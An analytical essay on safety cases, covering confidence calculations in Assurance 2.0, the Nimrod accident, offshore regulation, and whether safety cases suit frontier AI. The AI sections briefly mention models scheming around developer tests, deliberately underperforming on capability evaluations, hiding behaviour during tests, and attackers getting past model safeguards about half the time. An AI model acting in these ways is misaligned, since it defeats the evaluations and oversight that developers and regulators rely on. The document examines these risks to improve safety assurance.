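Assurance 2.0 originally offered both calculations. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, because the results are always very low at the top of a large argument. Breaking a vague claim into several precise ones can improve an argument but lower its score.

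Their new method depends on how the claims support the conclusion. They take three claims, held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence, and show how much this matters:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and any dependence is possible | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
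| Each builds on the ones before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 85% |
| Each addresses the whole conclusion, but they overlap completely | The highest of the three | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole conclusion independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

In the third row, 89 and 95 per cent are the chances that the second and third claims are true if the earlier ones are. The same three starting figures can produce almost any result from 55 per cent to near certainty. A reviewer who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether it reflects good evidence or a generous assumption about how the claims are related.

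### Critics of the numbers

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA report that became a journal article in 2017. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples, and many of the methods then gave implausible results.

In one example, the argument for a system's safety was that its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. In another example, they averaged their confidence in two claims, 95 and 50 per cent, to get 72.5 per cent. When they replaced the stronger claim with ten smaller ones, each also at 95 per cent, the average rose to 90.9 per cent.

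Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after they have accepted the argument as sound, and that nobody would accept a list of hazards that was almost certainly incomplete. Their own method multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so it would give 0.009 per cent confidence in the hazard example. They call the example with ten smaller claims contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole.

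These are good answers to the specific examples, but Graydon and Holloway's broader objection is that the inventors of such methods usually support them with an illustration instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Bloomfield and Rushby's replies are also illustrations. A proper test would be difficult because it would mean collecting hundreds of comparable arguments rated at 95 per cent and checking whether about one in 20 was wrong. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one a positive view.

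There is still a case for using numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. A number would at least have exposed the disagreement. In a revised version of the same paper, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still treat logic and the search for defeaters, or doubts about the argument, as the main tests, with probability as an additional tool. Other work, such as *Defeater Cards* (2026), deals with how to characterise and manage defeaters.

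### A trial on a frontier AI argument

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model is too weak at cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk. They used a template from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A developer can test whether its model helps with known kinds of attack, but it can't test for kinds that nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on detecting new attacks after release and withdrawing the model.

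Barrett and colleagues expanded part of this into a claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim rests on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five, and the developer switches the model off within one more. A side-claim is that there is no delay between these stages. Three more side-claims are about the evidence, for example that a drill of the shutdown procedure was realistic.

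They then assigned a confidence to each of the seven elements. The figures were hypothetical and ranged from 60 to 90 per cent. Multiplying them gave

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 17 per cent.

Adding up the doubts gave a minimum confidence of zero. For 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, each element would need about 99.3 per cent, and that claim is only a small part of the full safety case. Barrett and colleagues say that adding up doubts assumes independence, but the minimum it gives holds however the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that multiplication is the right method here, because each stage depends on the success of the one before.

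The calculation was more useful for comparing doubts. One doubt was that new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, and another was that executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. On the hypothetical figures, refuting the first would raise confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20 per cent. A team with limited time could use this comparison to decide which to investigate first.

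The authors also tried to estimate how likely the template's defeaters were to hold. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Instead of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies estimated a 67 per cent chance that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, and a 19 per cent chance that models scheme to get around the developer's tests.

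Ten runs of the procedure gave estimates that differed by only a few percentage points. But copies of one model share the same training and can all make the same mistake, so their agreement does little to show that the estimates are accurate. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the method was better calibrated than the site's own forecasts, but calibration on public events is weak evidence that it can predict whether executives would switch off a profitable model.

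Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how weighty the evidence must be or how much total confidence is enough. It also requires someone to assess the risk from any remaining doubt. If monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, they must estimate the damage from an attack nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues concluded that numerical confidence estimates are useful for comparing versions of an argument, but are not a trustworthy measure of confidence in the whole argument. Goemans and colleagues had already identified a related problem in their template. Because frontier models are opaque and can act in so many ways, it is hard to claim that any safety analysis is complete.

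### Two independent lines of argument

A developer can try to reduce doubt by supporting the same claim in two different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a program that must contain no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run. Suppose that testing justifies 95 per cent confidence in this, and that static analysis, which examines the code without running it, justifies 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is

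0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent,

so the two together justify 99.5 per cent confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that reviewers are only 90 per cent confident that the two lines are diverse and independent enough. They multiply 99.5 by 90 per cent and get just under 90 per cent. But testing alone justified 95 per cent, and a second line of evidence in favour shouldn't make anyone less confident. If the only worry is that the lines overlap, the worst case is complete overlap, which still leaves 95 per cent. A fairer calculation would be

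0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95 ≈ 99 per cent.

Even this is too generous if both lines rely on the same mistake. Suppose the boiler owner asks two consultants whether the relief valve is large enough for the new burner. They use different software and never speak to each other, but both take the steam output from the old design report. Both would get the wrong answer, and their agreement would make the owner more confident in it.

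Suppose that the first consultant's conclusion is 95 per cent likely to be right and the second's 90 per cent, and that in each case three percentage points of the doubt come from the shared steam figure. That leaves doubts of 2 and 7 points which the consultants don't share. The chance that both conclusions are wrong is then

0.03 + (0.02 × 0.07) / 0.97 ≈ 3.1 per cent,

which is six times the 0.5 per cent for independent lines. A third consultant using the same report could never bring it below 3 per cent, but checking the burner's nameplate might.

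Software has the same problem when programmers and testers work from one specification. If the specification is wrong, the program can do the wrong thing and still pass its tests. In Bloomfield and Rushby's model, which used invented probabilities, a faulty program passed its tests 33 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 13 per cent when testing could begin only after reviewers had judged the specification easy to test against.

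To support a claim that its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, a frontier AI developer could use both automated tests and a trial in which human experts work with the model. A model that deliberately underperformed could make both results misleading, so they are not fully independent evidence. The developer would need separate evidence that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

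## Do safety cases prevent accidents?

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a duct at about 400°C, in a part of the fuselage with no system for putting out fires. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed only the year before.

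That safety case plainly failed. It is much harder to find out whether safety cases in general prevent accidents, because disasters are rare and industries tend to adopt safety cases alongside other reforms.

### The Nimrod's safety case

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the danger to three design decisions. In about 1969 the manufacturer ran the hot duct through a bay beside a fuel tank. The manufacturer's successor added more hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft only in September 2002, so the Nimrod's safety case covered a type that had already flown for over 30 years.

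The review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three organisations. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, did the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod did the third, and the defence technology firm QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave QinetiQ and the ministry's team the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. Haddon-Cave later said that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. QinetiQ signed without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73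 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader told the inquest that an explosion in that bay had been graded "improbable".

Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Its authors mostly assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Those years were evidence of safety, but much of that evidence came from before the permanent refuelling equipment and the heavy operations of the late 1990s. A hot duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which was recent evidence against the assumption.

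### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" in a passage that *A simple end-to-end guide to COMAH report writing and Management* (Manton and Eccles) quotes at length. He thought military safety cases had generally produced a culture of "paper safety" to the detriment of real safety. In his account, consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring their age. Auditors then checked whether the consultants had followed the process.

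Railway inspectors had made similar complaints to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. One said that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another said that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but change them:

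- The armed services and their regulator should write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment.
- Each type of aircraft should have one concise document for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.
- The documents should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".
- Their name should be "risk cases", to show that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety.
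- Their definition should be "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

The last item would have changed the standard of proof as well as the claim. "Reasonable confirmation" sounds easier to achieve than the "compelling" case the ministry had required. In his speech to the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. But the ministry still uses the name "safety case" in its current safety manual and still asks for a compelling one. His criticisms have had a more lasting influence than his new name, and the nuclear regulator ONR devotes an appendix of its guide to them.

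Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, for example, says the review found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave did say that bad safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security, but he also concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Both the dangerous duct and the belief that the aircraft was safe existed long before the safety case. The accident is therefore strong evidence that a safety case can fail to correct complacency, but weaker evidence that safety cases cause complacency.

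### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Haddon-Cave also complained that authors argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be. In the best-known academic critique, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), MIT engineering professor Nancy Leveson warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

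An engineer asked to show that a boiler's relief valve is large enough will look for and find the flow calculation and the maker's certificate, but is less likely to walk round the boiler and notice the new burner than an engineer asked to find out how the boiler could burst. The regulator can also pick up this bias and check each step of a well-organised argument without asking what it leaves out.

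Safety engineers have disputed how much this bias matters. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why it did not cripple civil aviation, where manufacturers' own engineers often approve designs for the FAA. The 737 MAX crashes later weakened that argument. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* accepts that the bias is real but replies that British and Australian offshore regulators exist to challenge what operators submit. Wilkinson had helped build both regimes, so he knew how they worked but also had a reason to defend them.

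Haddon-Cave's advisers at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, suggested a modest change in which authors would argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe" and point out where the controls still need work. A Nimrod safety case in that form would at least have had to list the open hazards.

A more radical change would be to make engineers argue that the system is dangerous, and to approve it if they fail. That would reverse the burden of proof, as happened on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. Failing to prove danger is evidence of safety only if the engineers searched thoroughly, and arguing that they did would bring back the safety argument. It is better to keep the claim of safety and pay other people to attack it, as reviewers do when they look for defeaters.

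### Starting at the design stage

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work at York, regard confirmation bias as a credible objection to safety cases. They reject another common criticism, that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Researchers at York and Adelard have recommended since the 1990s that engineers develop the safety case alongside the design.

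Timing affects what a safety case can achieve. If someone had asked in 1969 what would happen when fuel touched the hot duct, the designers could have changed a drawing. By 2004 the same question could have led to expensive work on an entire fleet, or to grounding it. Pressure to avoid such measures can produce what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case", in which the author admits that something doesn't quite work and then explains why that is acceptable. He and McDermid also thought it counterproductive to reconstruct, decades later, the safety case that designers should have written at the time. For an old aircraft, they would start with how people operate it now and which risks need action first.

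Starting the safety case early and having sceptical reviewers should both help, but the reviewers have to do the work, which the Nimrod's independent adviser did not do properly. Habli and colleagues admit significant uncertainty about how far companies' practice differs from the methods researchers publish.

### Evidence from the North Sea

Britain's offshore industry should be a good place to look for an effect, because it adopted safety cases on known dates after a disaster. Unfortunately, disasters are so rare that counting them proves little. Suppose that without safety cases British waters would have a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha once every 20 years on average. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen would take

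3 × 20 = 60 years

without one. There has been none in the 31 years since operators finished putting the regime in place. But even if safety cases made no difference, the chance of such a run would be

e^(−31/20) ≈ 21 per cent.

Minor injuries are common enough to measure, but Wilkinson points out that their rate does not correlate with the risk of a disaster. For example, a company can get its workers to hold the handrail and still neglect its gas pipes.

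Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support her claim. The data he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime, so they do not allow a comparison of accident rates before and after it. Comparing industries is also difficult, because governments usually impose safety cases on industries that are already dangerous.

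HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". This evidence came from risk figures that operators had calculated in a limited number of safety cases. Such figures can fall because a platform has become safer or because an engineer has made less pessimistic assumptions, so using them to show that safety cases work is close to circular.

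HSE also paid researchers from Aberdeen University to survey managers and workers. Managers generally supported the regime and said it had focused attention on the most important risks. Workers said they felt more confident about safety, but people had also been confident that the Nimrod was safe.

The survey covered 21 companies and tried to separate the effect of the regulations from everything else that followed Piper Alpha. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Of the other 12, ten named the Cullen report as the main influence. Since the regulations put much of that report into law, nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Companies had also modified their platforms after the disaster, and a 1989 law dealt with emergency valves on pipelines. HSE estimated that complying with the safety case regulations would cost the industry £1.2 billion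 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

HSE later came to think that it was spending too much time assessing safety cases. According to a UK government review, one aim of the 2005 version of the regulations was to move a significant part of HSE's resources from this work to inspection and verification, "with expected greater benefits for safety". This implies that HSE saw diminishing returns from assessment.

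### The missing comparison

Studies of other industries have the same limitations. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. Vectra found mixed opinions on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that they were worth the cost. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* suggests that safety cases could benefit hospitals, for example by helping clinicians think about risk in a more structured way. These effects could plausibly prevent accidents, but the findings don't measure how many accidents were prevented.

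Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and Habli and colleagues describe accounts of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Their assessment is notable because it comes from York, where Goal Structuring Notation was developed. They add that the evidence for most other safety work is also poor, because its effects are so hard to measure.

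Habli and colleagues also think that asking whether safety cases work is the wrong question. A safety case costs money that a company might otherwise spend on inspections, training or better equipment, so it has to do more good than those would. To test this properly, researchers would need similar projects with and without safety cases, and few companies would pay to do the same work twice. Habli and colleagues therefore recommend studying each step by which a safety case is supposed to help. For example, a researcher could count the hazards that engineers first discovered while writing a safety case and check how many led to a change in the design.

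England may offer a chance for a better comparison. The Building Safety Act 2022, passed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, requires whoever is responsible for a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high to prepare a safety case report. The regulator assesses the buildings in batches over several years. If it chose some of each batch at random, researchers could compare repairs and fire-alarm failures in assessed buildings with those in buildings still waiting. This would measure only the value of the assessment, because every building needs a report.

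### Reports that regulators sent back

Regulators know a good deal about the faults in the reports they receive. When British chemical sites submitted their first reports under COMAH, HSE and the environment agencies initially returned up to 30 per cent for more work. The scheme covered just over 350 sites, so that could mean about 100 reports. Britton gives three main reasons. Many operators listed possible accidents and safety measures without showing which measure prevented which accident. Others did not explain why they could do no more. Some cited a company standard without explaining what it covered or why it was relevant.

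*"Demonstration" Under COMAH* (Patterson and Berentzen, 2001) reports that inspectors said they wanted "demonstration not assertion". Patterson managed process safety at the chemical company Hickson & Welch, and Berentzen worked for the industry's trade association. They describe an imaginary plant whose operator has a maintenance system for a pressure vessel and satisfactory reports on it from outside inspectors. An assessor could still ask which standard the designers used, how it differs from the current one, who reassessed the vessel, and how the operator knows this person was competent. Each question is reasonable, but there is no obvious point at which to stop asking.

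In March 2001 the regulators and the industry held a workshop to write four model demonstrations that both sides would accept. They ran out of time and could not agree on how much detail a report needed. The regulations had taken effect two years earlier, and operators were already receiving improvement notices for inadequate reports.

Patterson and Berentzen say that these notices generally required changes to the report, not the plant. In 2000 Hickson & Welch's safety, health and environment department put about half its effort into writing the company's report, at the expense of normal safety work. Patterson and Berentzen spoke for companies that disliked the regime, and they may have undervalued what it revealed. An operator who can't say which measure prevents a tank from overflowing may discover that none does. Neither side reported how often operators made such discoveries, which would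 have been much better evidence than the number of reports returned.

Dutch inspectors avoided the dispute by joining the companies' project boards and guiding them as they wrote their safety cases. This made rejection very unlikely, but it also increased the risk that worried Leveson, because inspectors who have helped write an argument find it harder to doubt.

### What acceptance tells an outsider

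Acceptance is useful evidence only if unsafe systems are much less likely than safe ones to receive it. Suppose that nine in ten plants of some kind are acceptably safe, and that the regulator accepts the reports of 95 per cent of those. If it also accepts 70 per cent of the reports from unsafe plants, the chance that a plant with an accepted report is safe is

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 92 per cent.

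Acceptance has raised an outsider's confidence by only two percentage points. If the regulator accepts just 20 per cent of the unsafe plants, the outsider can be about 98 per cent confident that an accepted plant is safe.

Nobody can look up how often regulators accept safety reports for unsafe plants, because that would require knowing which of the accepted plants are unsafe. A regulator that returns 30 per cent of reports is clearly reading them, but it may be returning them because they are badly written rather than because the plants are unsafe.

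An outsider can still ask whether the reviewers of a safety case read the underlying evidence, whether the people who run the system helped write the case, and whether it led to any changes beyond the document itself. The Nimrod's safety case would have done poorly on these questions.

Even a badly supported safety case can be of some use to an outsider who can read it. It commits the operator to specific claims, such as a corrosion rate or a shutdown time, that an inspector can later check against the real system. An outsider who sees only the regulator's acceptance must rely on the regulator to have checked those claims.

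## Do the standards of regulated industries fit frontier AI?

In 2024 two groups of researchers, citing practice in other industries, proposed that developers of frontier AI should make safety cases, as operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms do. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arguments that developers could use, and Buhl and colleagues explained why companies and regulators might want safety cases. Safety engineers have since objected that the AI versions leave out much of what those industries do, and some AI safety researchers think the format is a poor choice for AI.

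### The proposal

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that developers could make. In an inability argument, developers claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Testers support this claim by working out how someone could do harm with the model, designing tasks that those plans would require, and showing that the model fails at them even after extra training on similar tasks. In a control argument, developers claim that safeguards such as monitoring would prevent a catastrophe. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that the model could do great harm but claim that it reliably won't. In a deference argument, they rely on the judgement of other AI systems that they already have reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use these arguments in this order as models become more capable.

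Under this approach, regulators don't need to know which precautions work, as they would to write detailed rules. Buhl and colleagues doubt that anyone knows this for frontier AI. Developers also know more about their models than officials do, and there are only a few developers, most of which can afford the cost. It therefore makes sense to let them choose their own methods and require them to justify the result. Buhl and colleagues admit that reviewing safety cases takes subjective judgement, so a bad one might pass or a regulator might do a company favours. They suggest, among other things, requiring safety cases at first without giving regulators the power to block a release, so that officials can gain experience.

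But the same ignorance makes a safety case hard to judge. An inspector can compare the boiler owner's argument with a code for boilers and with other owners' arguments, but the first regulator to read a safety case for a powerful AI model will have little to compare it with.

Even the acceptance criterion is unsettled. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe during the period of deployment as an example of a limit. Buhl and colleagues' example is one in ten million per year. For a deployment lasting a year, the first limit allows

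0.001 / 0.0000001 = 10,000

times as much risk as the second. Both figures are illustrations, and the two groups define the harm slightly differently, but regulators of nuclear plants don't have to choose between limits this far apart.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that most research on safety cases for AI uses the term without the method. The main reason for using safety cases for AI is their record in other industries, and that reason no longer applies if AI developers don't adopt those industries' methods. Feakins and colleagues say that developers should then call the result something else.

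Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. A traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. The AI versions mostly explain why a developer may release a model it has already built. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step. An AI developer makes comparable decisions when it chooses the training data or considers an architecture whose reasoning would be harder to read. If it starts its safety case only after the model is finished, it can report that it found no danger but may have little to say about how it made the model safe.

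Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards in AI safety cases too narrow. Engineers normally list the possible sources of harm, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, remove or reduce what they can, and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI safety cases tend to start from a few catastrophes instead. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. A model that flatters its users could harm many of them psychologically without meeting such a definition.

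Some of their complaints are more technical. In the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues also note that none of the AI research they surveyed had been formally peer reviewed.

Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Clymer and colleagues based their framework on an established engineering method for tracing how the parts of a system can fail, and they want auditors to keep checking safety cases after release. However, they analyse only catastrophic hazards and focus on decisions about deployment. They also suggest that reviewers read each safety case alongside a "risk case", which sets out the argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected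 risk cases, which Haddon-Cave had meant to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was the operator's own document, so the Ministry's decision is no reason to do without an opposing argument.

The complaint about timing is harder to answer, and some evidence supports it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge after training. Researchers have reversed some of these by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to work better for models that anyone can download and modify. A developer that first thinks about its safety argument when the model is ready has missed the chance to remove that material.

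### A worked example and a problem with ALARP

Feakins and colleagues sketch their alternative in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only appears to be aligned with its developer's aims. For each, the developer must argue that it took suitable measures during development, at release and afterwards.

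They also work through the weapons hazard in steps. The training data contain relevant information, and there is too much data to remove all of it, so the developer uses human ratings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone with authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the known side effect that training on human ratings may make the model flatter users more.

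The example shows where decisions about training belong in the argument, which is an improvement on testing the finished model alone. But it doesn't show that the method can produce a convincing safety case, because it isn't about an actual model. Its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it can't establish that any one of them is safe. It also covers only two hazards and doesn't estimate the remaining risk from either.

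Feakins and colleagues recommend the ALARP principle for deciding when to stop reducing a risk. They recognise that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite. Their answer is that a developer may still go ahead if further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. To see what this would require, suppose that the chance of extinction is one in ten million per year, and count only the 8 billion people alive today:

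8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 expected deaths per year.

At the boiler owner's £2 million per death, preventing the deaths is worth £1.6 billion a year. With the factor of ten that HSE suggested for high risks to the public, the developer might have to spend up to £16 billion a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the figure rises to £16 trillion, more than any company could pay. The spending that ALARP requires therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

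### The BIG argument

An earlier proposal from York, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), tries to fit frontier AI into a wider safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, and covers who benefits and who bears the risk. It is integrated if it connects the ethical, social and technical claims, and grounded if it keeps the established methods of safety engineering. The ethical argument at the top rests on an argument about the whole system, including the people who work with it, which in turn rests on arguments about the AI models inside.

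One example is a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients often need drugs called vasopressors to raise their blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can be dangerous. In 2,160 decisions from real cases, clinicians had made a large change 3 per cent of the time, but the program recommended one 35 per cent of the time. The researchers changed its training to penalise large changes and gave it information about how the dose was changing, and its rate fell to 8 per cent. A reader can see the danger to the patient, how the training was changed to address it, and the measured result. But 8 per cent is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so someone must explain why that is acceptable.

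This worked because the researchers knew what the program was for and could name a specific danger. Habli and colleagues accept that a general-purpose model usually has no such context, so they propose dividing the work. The developer would show with high confidence that the model lacks behaviour that would be worrying in any setting, such as hiding what it does during tests. Anyone planning to use the model in a particular setting, such as a hospital, would then assess the risks of that use.

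That division makes sense for a hospital, which has engineers and managers who can take responsibility. It is less useful when a member of the public asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, because there is no one between the model and the user to make the second half of the argument. For the general-purpose model itself, Habli and colleagues mostly redraw Clymer and colleagues' four arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. They also concede that designing for safety may be one of the hardest goals, given how developers build these models.

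### Is a safety case the wrong thing to ask for?

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in a 2025 Redwood Research blog post, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, that safety cases would harm the reasoning of the people who used them, because researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will start to think like advocates. He expects this to be worse in AI than in other industries because an AI company would probably go ahead even without a good safety case, and would want the document to make the company look good.

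He would rather have companies publish risk reports containing the strongest evidence for and against danger, such as incidents, broken commitments, the views of employees, and gaps in what the company knows. Outside experts without a financial interest would review the report and say whether the company had removed anything important before publishing it. In his view, the report wouldn't necessarily have to state how high the risk is.

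Greenblatt anticipates the objection that this takes the burden of proof off developers. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be scarce, and the company controls much of it. The same lack of evidence would seem to justify stopping if the company had to argue for safety, but continuing if critics had to find compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that exposing the flaws would be enough to stop a release. He would still consider including a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

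Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already includes evidence about risk collected throughout development, so Greenblatt is criticising only the AI version. This doesn't answer his point about incentives. The organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case worked in an industry with decades of experience of the method, and they still treated the document as something to finish. But a risk report without a conclusion could fail as the warnings before the *Challenger* launch did. The engineers who opposed the launch presented real evidence of danger, but it didn't stop the launch because nobody insisted on proof of safety. It is therefore better for the developer to commit to a claim and publish the contrary evidence beside it.

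Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a safety case requires too little. As they understand the approach, a developer could make one compelling argument, either that its model lacks a dangerous ability or that it refuses dangerous requests, and then stop testing. They want developers to measure both, with and without safeguards.

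To illustrate why, they tested four models from 2024 on questions about dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70 to 75 per cent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 per cent, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 per cent. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and the others with 10 to 15 per cent. Suppose that a regulator treats a score above 60 per cent as dangerous. Then o1 must rely on its refusals, and GPT-4o has no good argument of either kind. If the limit is 80 per cent, all four models pass as incapable, and a developer that stops there never learns how often GPT-4o complies. (The researchers used only 39 dangerous requests, so 10 to 15 per cent means four to six of them.)

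Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading of the Ministry of Defence's standard, rightly noting that the ministry expects suppliers to manage safety until the equipment goes out of service. But Bowen and colleagues have a good reason to ask for both measurements, because a developer could satisfy the usual one-sentence definition of a safety case with a single line of argument. A developer that doesn't need its safeguards today may also need them for its next model, and will want to know whether they work.

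### How a frontier model differs from a boiler

Engineers know most of the ways a boiler can fail, because boilers have been failing for over two centuries and physics limits the possibilities. Researchers are still discovering new ways for AI models to fail. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, after further training to write insecure code, gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Someone listing hazards beforehand would probably have missed this one. A developer can't claim that its list of hazards is complete, so its safety argument has to allow for failures that nobody has thought of.

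It is also harder to state what a frontier model will be used for. The boiler owner only has to show that the boiler is safe to supply steam in one building. Buhl and colleagues accept that a safety case for a frontier model need not be limited to a specific use, because many people will often use the model in open-ended ways. But the developer must defend its claim for everything those people might ask. The developer can narrow the claim by restricting access or removing tools, but not if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), because anyone can then run and alter the model without the developer's knowledge.

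A popular model builds up operating experience quickly. A boiler that runs continuously for 25 years logs about 219,000 hours, and a widely used chatbot can have that many conversations in a day. This experience is useful evidence about common errors, but much less useful for assessing the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, or the safety of a version that the developer released last week.

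The presence of attackers is a more basic difference. Steam doesn't look for the weakest weld. In the tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, attackers given ten attempts got past a model's safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have a 6.7 per cent chance of success, and 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97 per cent.

Most of these successes would do little harm in practice.

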